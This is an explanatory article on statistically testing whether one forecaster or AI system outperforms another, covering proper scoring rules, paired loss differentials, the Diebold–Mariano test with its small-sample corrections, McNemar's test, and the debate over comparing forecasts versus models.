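# Testing whether one AI system or forecaster is better than another

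## What does it mean for one forecaster to be better than another?

Forecasting tournaments and AI leaderboards rank forecasters by average score. A forecaster here is any person, team, market or AI system that gives a probability or a number for a future outcome. Some gaps in the ranking come from skill and would reappear if the organisers ran the contest again with new questions, while others come from luck and would shrink or reverse. Statisticians have developed tests to tell the two apart. The best known, the Diebold–Mariano test, comes from economics, and people who evaluate AI systems now use close relatives of it.

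All these tests start from a loss, a number that measures how bad one forecast was once the outcome is in. Lower is better.

### Scoring a forecast

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer: will a certain bill pass by the end of March? Forecaster A says 80%.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. If the bill passes, A's loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, A's loss is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50% to every question always gives a loss of 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

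The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a loss, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so A loses 0.22 if the bill passes and 1.61 if it fails. The Brier score of a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus shows that moving from 99% to 99.9% reduces a forecaster's loss by about 0.009 if the event happens and increases it by 2.3 if it does not.

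Metaculus also uses a head-to-head score. Forecaster A's score against forecaster B is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability for what happened to B's, and higher is better. Suppose A gave the bill an 80% chance of passing and B gave it 60%. If it passes, A scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about +29. If it fails, A scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. Each point corresponds to putting roughly 1% more probability, in relative terms, on what happened. In 2024, Metaculus described this as its usual peer score, which measures a forecaster against the whole field, applied to a tournament with only two participants.

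These formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse expected score. A simpler rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, is not proper. Metaculus calculates that if forecasters were asked whether a fair die will land on six, one who honestly says 17% would score 0.72 on average under this rule, while one who says 5% would score 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster would do better on average.

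*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that if an event has true probability p and a forecaster states f, the expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when f = p. The second is the unpredictability of the question, which no forecaster can reduce.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a contestant may care about something other than expected score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a contestant who wants first place and doesn't much mind coming last can still gain by overstating their confidence.

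Many AI benchmarks don't use probabilities, and the model's answer is either right or wrong. They fit the same frame, with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which is a reasonable way to mark a mathematics exam. Some researchers also score probability forecasts this way, counting a forecast as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%. This is a poor way to score forecasts because any two on the same side of 50%, such as 51% and 99%, get the same loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

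### The choice of score can change the order

Under every strictly proper score, forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, but these scores can differ over which of two wrong forecasts is worse. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 70%. Their expected Brier scores are both 0.17, but their expected logarithmic losses are 0.545 and 0.526, so the forecaster who said 70% does better on the logarithmic score. Machete proves the general result that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% has the better expected logarithmic score.

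Which forecaster ranks higher also depends on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips, so its average Brier score is 0.125. A second knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some insight into the coin flips, which lowers its Brier score on them from 0.25 to 0.15. It averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, even though the first forecaster's perfect record on rare events is remarkable. Forecasting the base rate already scores 0.0475 on the rare events, so perfect predictions can improve the score very little.

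The two forecasters in the example are nearly tied under the logarithmic score. If the second forecaster's 0.15 comes from well-calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, the average losses are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. If the rare events happen 6% of the time instead of 5%, the first forecaster leads under the logarithmic score, while the second still leads comfortably under the Brier score.

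The same thing happens in real data, on a smaller scale. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast, rewarding each copy with a different proper score, and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had the better logarithmic loss (0.513 against 0.519), and the copy trained on the Brier score had the better Brier score (0.1648 against 0.1653). Both gaps are small and may well be due to luck. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven language models predict 104 football matches. Gemini had the best Brier score and logarithmic loss, but other models did best at picking the most likely result or the exact scoreline.

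Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many questions, and conclude that the score has to suit the use. The score also has to be chosen before the results are known because, as Metaculus observed, anyone who already knows them can usually find a scoring method that favours their preferred winner.

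### The score on these questions and the score on questions like them

Even with the score fixed, "A is better than B" can mean two things. It can mean that A had the lower average loss on the questions in the contest, which is a matter of record. It can also mean that A has the lower expected loss, which is the average it would reach over an endless supply of questions of the same kind. Readers nearly always infer the second from a ranking, although the ranking shows only the first.

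*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. When people talk about skill, they mean the expected score over that population, and the average score on the benchmark is only an estimate of it.

The estimate can be far off. A perfect forecaster who faces 100 unrelated questions, each with a true probability of 80%, will say 80% every time. The loss on each question is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 0.16. But through luck in the outcomes alone, the forecaster's average loss will fall between about 0.11 and 0.21 in roughly 95% of such contests. In real contests, the average also depends on which questions the organisers happened to ask.

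AI systems add another source of noise because the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scoring and evenly spread question difficulty, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this answer-to-answer noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging is worthwhile. It helps less in forecasting, because an event such as an election happens only once and averaging the model's answers doesn't reduce the randomness in the outcome.

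This problem arose in Metaculus's 2024 tournament for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Partway through, one bot ranked 40th on the leaderboard that compared bots with each other and first on the leaderboard that compared them with professional forecasters. It had lost 383 points by giving a 1% probability to an event that then happened, on a question the professionals had not forecast. Metaculus attributed the differences between the two rankings mostly to noise.

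### Comparing on the same questions

Much of the noise in an average score comes from the questions, and two forecasters who answer the same questions share it. The way to use this is to subtract before averaging. The loss differential is the loss of one forecaster minus the loss of the other on the same question. Here are six invented questions, scored with the Brier score:

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's loss | B's loss | Loss differential (A − B) |
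|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 2 | Yes | 30% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.64 | −0.15 |
| 3 | No | 10% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 4 | No | 70% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 6 | No | 20% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Average | | | | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The outcome of Question 2 surprised both forecasters, so both have a large loss on it, but most of that loss cancels in the differential. This happens because the expected Brier score includes a term, p(1 − p), that is the same for both forecasters. The term drops out of the expected difference, leaving only the forecasters' own errors.

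The standard error puts a number on the gain. It is the typical distance between an observed average and the expected value it estimates, over many repetitions of the contest with fresh questions. For unrelated questions it is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. (For right-or-wrong scoring there is a shortcut: a model with a share a of right answers on n questions has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), so 80 right out of 100 comes with a standard error of 4 percentage points.)

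In the table, A's average has a standard error of 0.094 and B's has one of 0.101. An analyst who saw only the two averages and treated them as unrelated would calculate a standard error of 0.138 for the gap between them. The average of the last column has a standard error of 0.049. Matching that precision by giving A and B separate sets of questions would take about eight times as many questions.

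Pairing reduces the variance of the gap more when the two sets of losses are more strongly correlated. If both sets vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula there yields a half. In the table the correlation is nearly 0.9. High correlations are plausible for AI models. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the probabilities that different models gave to the same match had an average correlation of 0.943.

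Unlike a count of wins, the average differential depends on the size of each win. In the spring 2026 round of its bot tournament, Metaculus found that a team of professionals outscored a team of bots on 64% of the questions. But the bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25, which is close to even, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

### Confidence intervals and p-values

A's lead of 0.05 is about one standard error. There are two common ways to report how much that is worth.

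A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated contests, provided the method's assumptions hold. With many questions, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed average. With only six, it extends 2.57 standard errors, and the interval for A's differential runs from −0.18 to +0.08. The data are compatible with A being anywhere from much better than B to somewhat worse.

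The hypothesis of equal predictive accuracy is that the expected loss differential is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. For the table, it is about 0.36, so if the forecasters were equally good, a gap at least this large relative to its standard error would occur in more than a third of such contests. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

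A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the hypothesis being tested is true and only chance is at work, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true or that chance alone produced the gap. Reading it that way is the most common of the many mistakes listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). In the summer 2026 round of the Metaculus tournament, the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the two teams are equally good. A large p-value also does not show that a gap is small. In the spring round, where the p-value was also far from significant, the 95% interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots.

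A small p-value does not make a gap large, either. With enough questions, a difference too slight for anyone to care about becomes significant.

It is also a mistake to treat two entrants on a leaderboard as tied whenever their intervals overlap. Greenland and colleagues give an example from separate samples in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet the test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. Overlap is even less informative when two forecasters answer the same questions, because their separate intervals include the shared variation in question difficulty that the loss differential removes.

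In the calculation for the table, "every other assumption" includes the assumptions that the six questions are unrelated and that nobody chose to compare A with B because the gap between them looked big. If either fails, the p-value can be tiny even when the two forecasters are equally skilled.

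## How does the Diebold–Mariano test work?

Francis Diebold, one of the two economists the test is named after, explains it with two imagined sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professionals and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds (*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, 2012). The loss is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between forecast and actual inflation. The average loss is 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bond market. Even if their expected losses were identical, one would have come out ahead by chance, so the question is whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

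The two averages alone aren't enough to tell whether one forecaster is better. The gap of 0.12 between them would be convincing if its standard error were 0.04, but very weak evidence if the standard error were also 0.12. Most of the test consists of estimating that standard error correctly.

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, wanted a test that works with almost any loss function and tolerates forecast errors that are biased, far from normally distributed, correlated over time, or correlated between the two forecasters. *Econometrica* rejected the paper with a quarter-page report that, according to Diebold, expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995, and by 2012 it had more than 3,000 citations.

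### The statistic and its assumption

Let d be the loss differential in one period, T the number of periods, and d̄ the average differential. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / (standard error of d̄)

If the two forecasters have equal predictive accuracy and T is large, DM follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of comparisons.

This result assumes only that the loss differential is covariance stationary. Its expected value must be the same in every period, and its variance must be constant, finite and above zero. The covariance between two differentials must depend only on how many periods separate them, so the covariance between January and March is the same as between June and August.

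The assumption doesn't mention how anyone produced the forecasts. An analyst can therefore apply the test to surveys, market prices or a commercial system whose workings are secret. (Economists disagree about whether it can also compare the models behind the forecasts.)

The test also doesn't require each forecaster's own losses to be stable. Inflation may become much harder to predict in a crisis, for example, which raises both forecasters' losses. Diebold points out that the shared increase cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, so the differential can be stable even when neither loss is.

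Still, the assumption can fail, for example when one forecaster learns during the contest and the other doesn't, so that the expected differential drifts. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) shows that the standard test then rejects too rarely. In large samples it almost never rejects a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy, and it can miss real differences. Diebold advises first plotting the differentials in order and checking for trends and sudden breaks.

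### Why the standard error allows for correlation over time

When the differentials are unrelated to one another, the standard error is the one from the previous section, the standard deviation divided by √T. But differentials from successive forecasts are often related. Suppose that every month, two forecasters predict inflation over the next twelve months. Their January and February forecasts have eleven months in common, so an oil shock in the summer makes both forecasts less accurate. If the shock increases one forecaster's errors more than the other's, it pushes several consecutive differentials in the same direction.

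The size of this effect depends on the autocovariances. Write γ₀ for the variance of the differential and γ₁, γ₂ and so on for the covariance between differentials one period apart, two periods apart and so on. In a long series, the variance of the average is approximately

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / T

The sum in brackets is the long-run variance. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, point out that small terms matter because there can be many of them. If differentials have a correlation of only 0.1 at each of the first five lags, the long-run variance is (1 + 2 × 0.5)γ₀ = 2γ₀, and the standard error is 41% larger than the simple formula gives.

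Analysts estimate the long-run variance by adding up autocovariances estimated from the data. They use a lag window, which keeps the autocovariances at short lags and drops or shrinks the rest. Without the window, the total would be exactly zero for any data set, because deviations from an average always sum to zero.

Diebold and Mariano's window gives full weight to lags up to h − 1 and no weight to longer lags, where h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. It stops at h − 1 because the errors of an optimal forecast come only from news that arrives after the forecast is made, so errors h or more periods apart have no news in common. A popular alternative, the Bartlett window, lowers the weights linearly as the lag grows.

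Real forecasts are seldom optimal, so the h − 1 rule can leave out correlation that matters. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compared professional forecasts of the current quarter's US unemployment rate with a naive forecast of no change, over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The correlation was 0.665 between differentials one quarter apart and 0.298 between those two quarters apart. Ignoring this correlation gave a statistic of 2.83, which looks like strong evidence for the professionals. Allowing for it with a Bartlett window reduced the statistic to 1.81.

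No window helps if the autocorrelation is strong enough. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, find that as autocorrelation rises, the test first loses its ability to detect real differences and then, past a certain point, starts rejecting equal accuracy when it is true. Naive benchmarks often cause this strong autocorrelation. In the paper's application to euro area inflation, one benchmark always predicts 2%, so its errors keep the same sign for long stretches. The test failed to separate it from a better forecast at short horizons. A good forecaster may therefore find it harder to show that it beats a poor rival than a decent one.

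### The test as a regression

Analysts can run the test in statistical software by regressing the loss differential on only a constant. The least-squares estimate of the constant is d̄. Its t-statistic, computed with a standard error that is robust to heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation (usually labelled HAC), is the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

This also makes the test easy to extend. Diebold suggests adding a variable that marks recessions. Its coefficient estimates how much the gap between the forecasters changes in a recession. Two forecasters can tie on average because one is better during recessions and the other is better the rest of the time.

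### Ten questions by hand

Suppose that every Monday for ten weeks, A and B each give the probability that a city's weekly flu cases will be higher two weeks later. The forecasts look two periods ahead, so h = 2, and each forecast's two-week window overlaps the next by one week. The numbers are invented, and the loss is the Brier score.

| Week | Outcome | A | B | Loss differential (A − B) | Deviation from average | Deviation × previous deviation |
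|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 60% | −0.12 | −0.06 | |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 60% | −0.15 | −0.09 | +0.0054 |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 70% | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.0018 |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 90% | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.0018 |
| 5 | Yes | 70% | 80% | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.0099 |
| 6 | Yes | 80% | 70% | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.0011 |
| 7 | No | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.0006 |
| 8 | No | 30% | 40% | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.0006 |
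| 9 | No | 20% | 40% | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.0006 |
| 10 | No | 40% | 50% | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.0018 |

The average differential is −0.06, in A's favour. The squared deviations add up to 0.0406, so γ₀ = 0.0406/10 = 0.00406. The last column adds up to 0.0188, so γ₁ = 0.00188. With h = 2, the window stops at the first lag, so the long-run variance is 0.00406 + 2 × 0.00188 = 0.00782.

The standard error is √(0.00782/10) = 0.028, so DM = −0.06/0.028 = −2.15, which gives a p-value of 0.03 under the normal distribution. An analyst who treated the ten weeks as unrelated would have used a standard error of √(0.00406/10) = 0.020 and reported DM = −2.98, with a p-value of 0.003.

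Even 0.03 is too optimistic, since the normal distribution is a large-sample result and ten is not a large sample.

### Corrections for small samples

In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction that is now routine. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, restate it in two steps. The analyst first multiplies the statistic by

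√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

which makes up for the tendency of the variance estimate to come out too small in short series. The analyst then compares the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal.

For the flu forecasts, the factor is √[(10 + 1 − 4 + 0.2)/10] = 0.849, which shrinks the statistic to −1.82. With nine degrees of freedom, the statistic would need an absolute value of at least 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.10. A may well be the better forecaster, but these ten overlapping questions don't establish it.

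Even with the correction, the estimated variance can be negative. A window with full weights adds noisy estimates of the autocovariances to γ₀, and enough negative ones can outweigh it. The statistic then can't be computed, because it requires the square root of a negative number. Harvey and his co-authors simulated contests between equally good forecasters. With forecasts six periods ahead, the estimate was negative in 12% to 22% of contests with 16 forecasts and in 37% to 42% of contests with eight. The estimate can't be negative at h = 1, where it contains only γ₀.

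Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the result automatically significant. They expected negative estimates to be rare. The simulation results below show how much the choice of remedy matters when negative estimates are not rare, using forecasts six periods ahead with strongly autocorrelated errors. The forecasters are equally good and the test has a nominal error rate of 10%, so every entry should be close to 10%.

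| Remedy | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a negative variance as significant | 45.2% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Count a negative variance as not significant | 8.5% | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| Ignore autocorrelation if the variance is negative | 24.0% | 20.8% | 13.5% |
| Always use a Bartlett window | 47.4% | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Fixed smoothing (narrower bandwidth) | 9.8% | 11.8% | 8.8% |

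The Bartlett window never gives a negative variance estimate, but it has the worst error rates in the table. With the usual critical values, a positive estimate that is far too small distorts the error rate as much as a negative one does.

Fixed smoothing, in the last row, also changes the critical values. The standard theory assumes that the window covers a vanishing share of the data as the series grows, so that the estimated standard error becomes exact. In a short series, the estimate is far from exact. Fixed-smoothing theory holds the amount of smoothing constant as the series grows, so its critical values account for the uncertainty about the standard error and are larger.

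Coroneo and Iacone's 2020 paper gives the details for two estimators. With a Bartlett window of 5 and 128 forecasts, the 5% critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.08. Their unemployment comparison had only 40 quarters and a window of 6, for which the same formula gives a critical value of 2.41. The statistic was 1.81, well below that and also below the 10% value of 1.98, although it would have exceeded the usual normal threshold of 1.64.

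The other estimator breaks the series of differentials into cycles of different lengths and averages the strength of the m slowest. Harvey and his co-authors used it for the last row of the table. The test's critical values then come from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For 40 quarters, Coroneo and Iacone set m = 3, which gives a 5% critical value of 2.45.

In their own simulations, with a nominal error rate of 5%, a test that ignored strong autocorrelation wrongly found a difference in 13% of comparisons, even with 120 forecasts. The error rates of the fixed-smoothing tests stayed close to 5%.

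The protection reduces power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. In one simulation by Harvey and colleagues, with eight forecasts one period ahead and a large real difference, the 1997 correction detected the difference in 71% of contests. Fixed smoothing detected it in 56% or 36%, depending on the bandwidth. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend the 1997 correction for forecasts one period ahead and fixed smoothing for longer horizons. That seems right as long as the differentials from one-period forecasts are uncorrelated, but in the unemployment comparison they were correlated.

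### Paired t-tests and McNemar's test

At h = 1, the window contains no autocovariances and the 1997 factor becomes √[(T − 1)/T]. The corrected statistic then equals the paired t-test statistic, which is often used for before-and-after measurements on the same patients. For unrelated questions with no natural order, running a paired t-test on the loss differentials is the same as running the Diebold–Mariano test. The confidence interval for the six questions in the previous section came from this test.

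If the answers are simply right or wrong, the differential can take only three values. It is −1 when A is right and B is wrong, +1 when B is right and A is wrong, and 0 when they agree. Let b be the number of questions that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. Quinn McNemar's test, from 1947, uses

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. This is almost the square of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. The one difference is that McNemar's formula calculates the variance as if the true gap were zero, while the t-test measures it around the observed gap. When the observed gap is small the two hardly differ.

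McNemar's formula excludes questions that A and B both get right or both get wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares formal specifications written by a language model for 20 problems, with and without a repair method called DRAGO. Both versions are right on seven problems, and both are wrong on four. DRAGO fixes eight errors and introduces one. Accuracy rises by 35 percentage points, but the formula uses only the nine problems on which DRAGO changed the result.

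With so few disagreements, the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. If neither version is better, each disagreement is a fair coin flip. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as eight to one in nine flips is 20/512, or 0.039. A paired t-test on the same 20 problems gives about 0.015, which overstates the evidence. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the common rule of using the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements and a slightly adjusted chi-squared version for 25 or more.

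Diebold and Lopez describe the same coin-flip calculation for forecasts in general and call it the sign test. The analyst counts the questions on which A had the smaller loss and ignores the margins. The calculation is exact for any number of independent questions, but it tests whether A wins more often than B, not whether A has the lower average loss. For right-or-wrong answers the two are equivalent, because every win has the same margin.

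Evaluations of language models now use both tests. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) introduces a Yiddish language model and compares it with a Llama model, using McNemar's exact test where each word is marked right or wrong and paired t-tests for continuous translation scores. Like the plain t-test, McNemar's test requires independent items, but words from the same sentence may be related.

### Overlapping intervals do not show a tie

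The example from Greenland and colleagues in the previous section showed that a difference can be significant even though the intervals overlap. Two 95% intervals just touch when the gap between the scores is 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. But the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error, which is normally smaller than that sum.

If two forecasters' scores each have a standard error of one point, their 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.92 points. But a gap of 2.77 points is already significant if they answered separate sets of questions. If they answered the same questions, the gap needed falls to 1.96 points when their losses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.88 points when the correlation is 0.9. At a gap of 0.88 points, the intervals overlap for more than three quarters of their length.

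The same thing happens with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose model A gets 82% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 79%. Their intervals overlap, running from 79.6% to 84.4% and from 76.5% to 81.5%. If the models disagree on only 90 questions, with A right on 60 and B on 30, McNemar's statistic is 30²/90 = 10, and the p-value is about 0.002.

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, gives this rule and warns that the difference can also be significant when the intervals do overlap. A reader who has only the intervals can therefore sometimes confirm a difference but never a tie. To learn more, the reader needs the loss differentials, or at least the number of questions on which the models disagreed.

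### Neural networks against yesterday's price

Sitaula and Opitz (2026) used the test in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They trained neural networks to predict the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 index of US shares, and compared them with the naive forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's. Earlier papers had reported large gains from such networks, but Sitaula and Opitz suspected that much of the gain came from loose evaluation, such as smoothing the prices that the forecasts had to match.

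Over 966 trading days, the naive forecast, which needs no training, had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 53.16 index points. Two kinds of network did slightly worse. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, had an error of 53.90 points, and a simpler recurrent network had an error of 53.71. Each network's forecast was the average of the forecasts from ten trained copies.

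The loss differential here is the network's squared error minus the naive forecast's. For the LSTM it averaged +79.5, with a corrected Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.35 and a p-value of 0.178. For the simpler network it averaged +58.5, with a statistic of 1.15 and a p-value of 0.250. Neither network's accuracy differs significantly from the naive forecast's.

Sitaula and Opitz warn against concluding that the networks are as good as the naive forecast, because the test had too little power to find a modest difference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 59 for the LSTM's average differential, which gives a 95% interval from about −36 to +195. In root mean squared error, the LSTM could be anywhere from 0.3 points better than the naive forecast to 1.8 points worse. This range rules out the gains of 30% to 40% that loose evaluation can produce, but not a small advantage.

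The true interval may be wider still. The forecasts are for one day ahead, so the h − 1 rule makes no allowance for autocorrelation. But turbulent days on the stock market cluster, and Harvey and colleagues note that this makes the loss differentials autocorrelated and requires a longer window. If the autocorrelation is positive, as it usually is with clustered volatility, a longer window would raise both p-values.

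## Does the test judge the forecasts or the system that made them?

The stock-market comparison at the end of the previous section could support three claims, each broader than the last. The first is about 966 daily forecasts from one set of trained networks. The second is about the training procedure, which someone else could repeat on new data. The third is about whether an LSTM with unlimited training data could predict prices more accurately than yesterday's price does. Economists have disagreed since the 1990s about which of these claims the Diebold–Mariano test can support.

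### A better model can make worse forecasts

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019) gives an example in which two forecasters predict a quantity that varies randomly around a constant mean μ, with a standard deviation of 1. Forecaster A always predicts zero. Forecaster B estimates μ by averaging 25 past values and predicts that average. Their forecasts are scored by squared error.

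If B knew μ exactly, its expected loss would be 1, while A's is 1 + μ². But B estimates μ with an average of 25 values, which has a variance of 1/25, so B's expected loss is 1.04. If μ is 0.1, A's expected loss is 1.01, so A makes better forecasts even though B has the better model.

In 1996 Kenneth West proposed a way of comparing models at their ideal parameter values, and by that standard B wins. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, describe this as comparing how accurate the models would be if they were estimated from infinite data. Such a test can favour the larger of two models even when the smaller one had the lower average loss in the contest. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether a variable such as the oil price is related to inflation.

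West's test uses forecasts made with estimated parameters, so its standard error has to allow for errors in the estimates. The variance has one part for the losses at the ideal parameters, one for the errors in the estimates, and one for the covariance between the two. The last two parts drop out if the forecasters had far more data for estimation than the analyst has for the test. They also drop out if the forecasters fitted their models by minimising the same loss the analyst uses to score them, because a small error in a parameter hardly changes the expected loss at its minimum.

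Giacomini and White (2003), in an earlier paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, object that nobody forecasts with ideal parameters. They compare forecasting methods, each including the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of estimation data. By their standard A is better, because B's estimation error counts against it.

Diebold takes the forecasts as given, however they were made. In his view the test was never meant for comparing models, though he admits that he and Mariano speculated about that use in their concluding remarks. Researchers who compare models this way usually set aside part of their data, estimate the models on the rest and "forecast" the part they set aside. Diebold objects that this wastes data, since the best established methods for choosing between models use the whole sample and penalise the extra parameters of larger models. He still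 thinks these simulated forecasts can help show when a model did well, for example during recessions.

Hansen and Timmermann, in a 2015 *Comment* on Diebold's paper, reply that searching through many models is less likely to produce a spurious improvement in simulated forecasts than within the sample. In their simulations, where none of the candidate predictors has any value, a researcher who picks the best four from a pool of 25 finds a "significant" improvement within the sample more than 70% of the time. On fresh data, a researcher would have to search all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20 to reach even a 5% chance of an equally large improvement. The protection is partial, because a researcher can also try different places to split the data, which can raise a 5% error rate above 20%.

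### When one model contains the other

B's model contains A's as the case where μ is zero. Statisticians call such models nested. If μ really is zero, both forecasters predict zero every time at the ideal parameters. Their loss differential is then always zero and has zero variance, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero divided by zero.

In practice B's estimate, b, is never exactly zero, so the statistic exists. For an outcome y, the loss differential is

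y² − (y − b)² = 2yb − b²

As B gets more data, b shrinks towards zero and the two forecasts converge. The average differential and its standard error shrink together, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. The term −b² always counts against B, and the scatter around it, which comes from 2yb, is proportional to b. If B estimates μ once from a large number of values and then makes the same number of forecasts, a one-sided test at the 5% level will declare B better in only about 2.5% of such contests.

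Clark and McCracken worked out special critical values for nested models, but these values depend on the models and on how the forecasters estimated them. Giacomini and White instead limit the data used for each estimate, so b keeps varying and the two forecasts never converge.

Two models can also converge when neither contains the other. One might predict inflation from oil prices and the other from wages. If neither variable helps predict inflation, both models' ideal forecasts are average inflation. Econometricians call these models overlapping. An analyst usually can't tell in advance whether two models overlap.

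Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve the problem by adding random noise. With P forecasts, an average differential d̄ and an estimated long-run variance V, their statistic is

(√P × d̄ + η × Z) / √(V + η² × S)

Here Z is the sum of P random draws from a standard normal distribution, divided by √P, and S is the average of the squared draws. The analyst chooses η so that it shrinks as the sample grows. If V stays well above zero, the noise becomes negligible and the result is the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic. If V falls toward zero, the noise dominates and the statistic still follows a standard normal distribution. Adding noise makes the test somewhat less powerful, and in a close case two analysts with different random draws could reach different conclusions.

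### A test for forecasters who keep their methods secret

West's correction requires the analyst to know how the forecasters estimated their models, which commercial forecasters seldom reveal. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, offer a test that doesn't need this information. It averages the loss differentials over a short moving window, finds the window whose average is furthest from zero, and compares that average with critical values for the maximum of many random quantities. The test builds on West's result that estimation error matters little when the test period is short relative to the estimation period, since each window is a very short test period.

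The test is robust to errors from fitting a model, even if the analyst knows nothing about the model, the fitting procedure or the amount of training data. This guarantee applies to large samples, and only if the fitting errors are small enough to become negligible within a window. The basic version also requires the distribution of forecast errors to be stable over time. A modified version, which scales each window by its local volatility, also works when volatility changes slowly. The paper covers nested models only through a simulation in its appendix.

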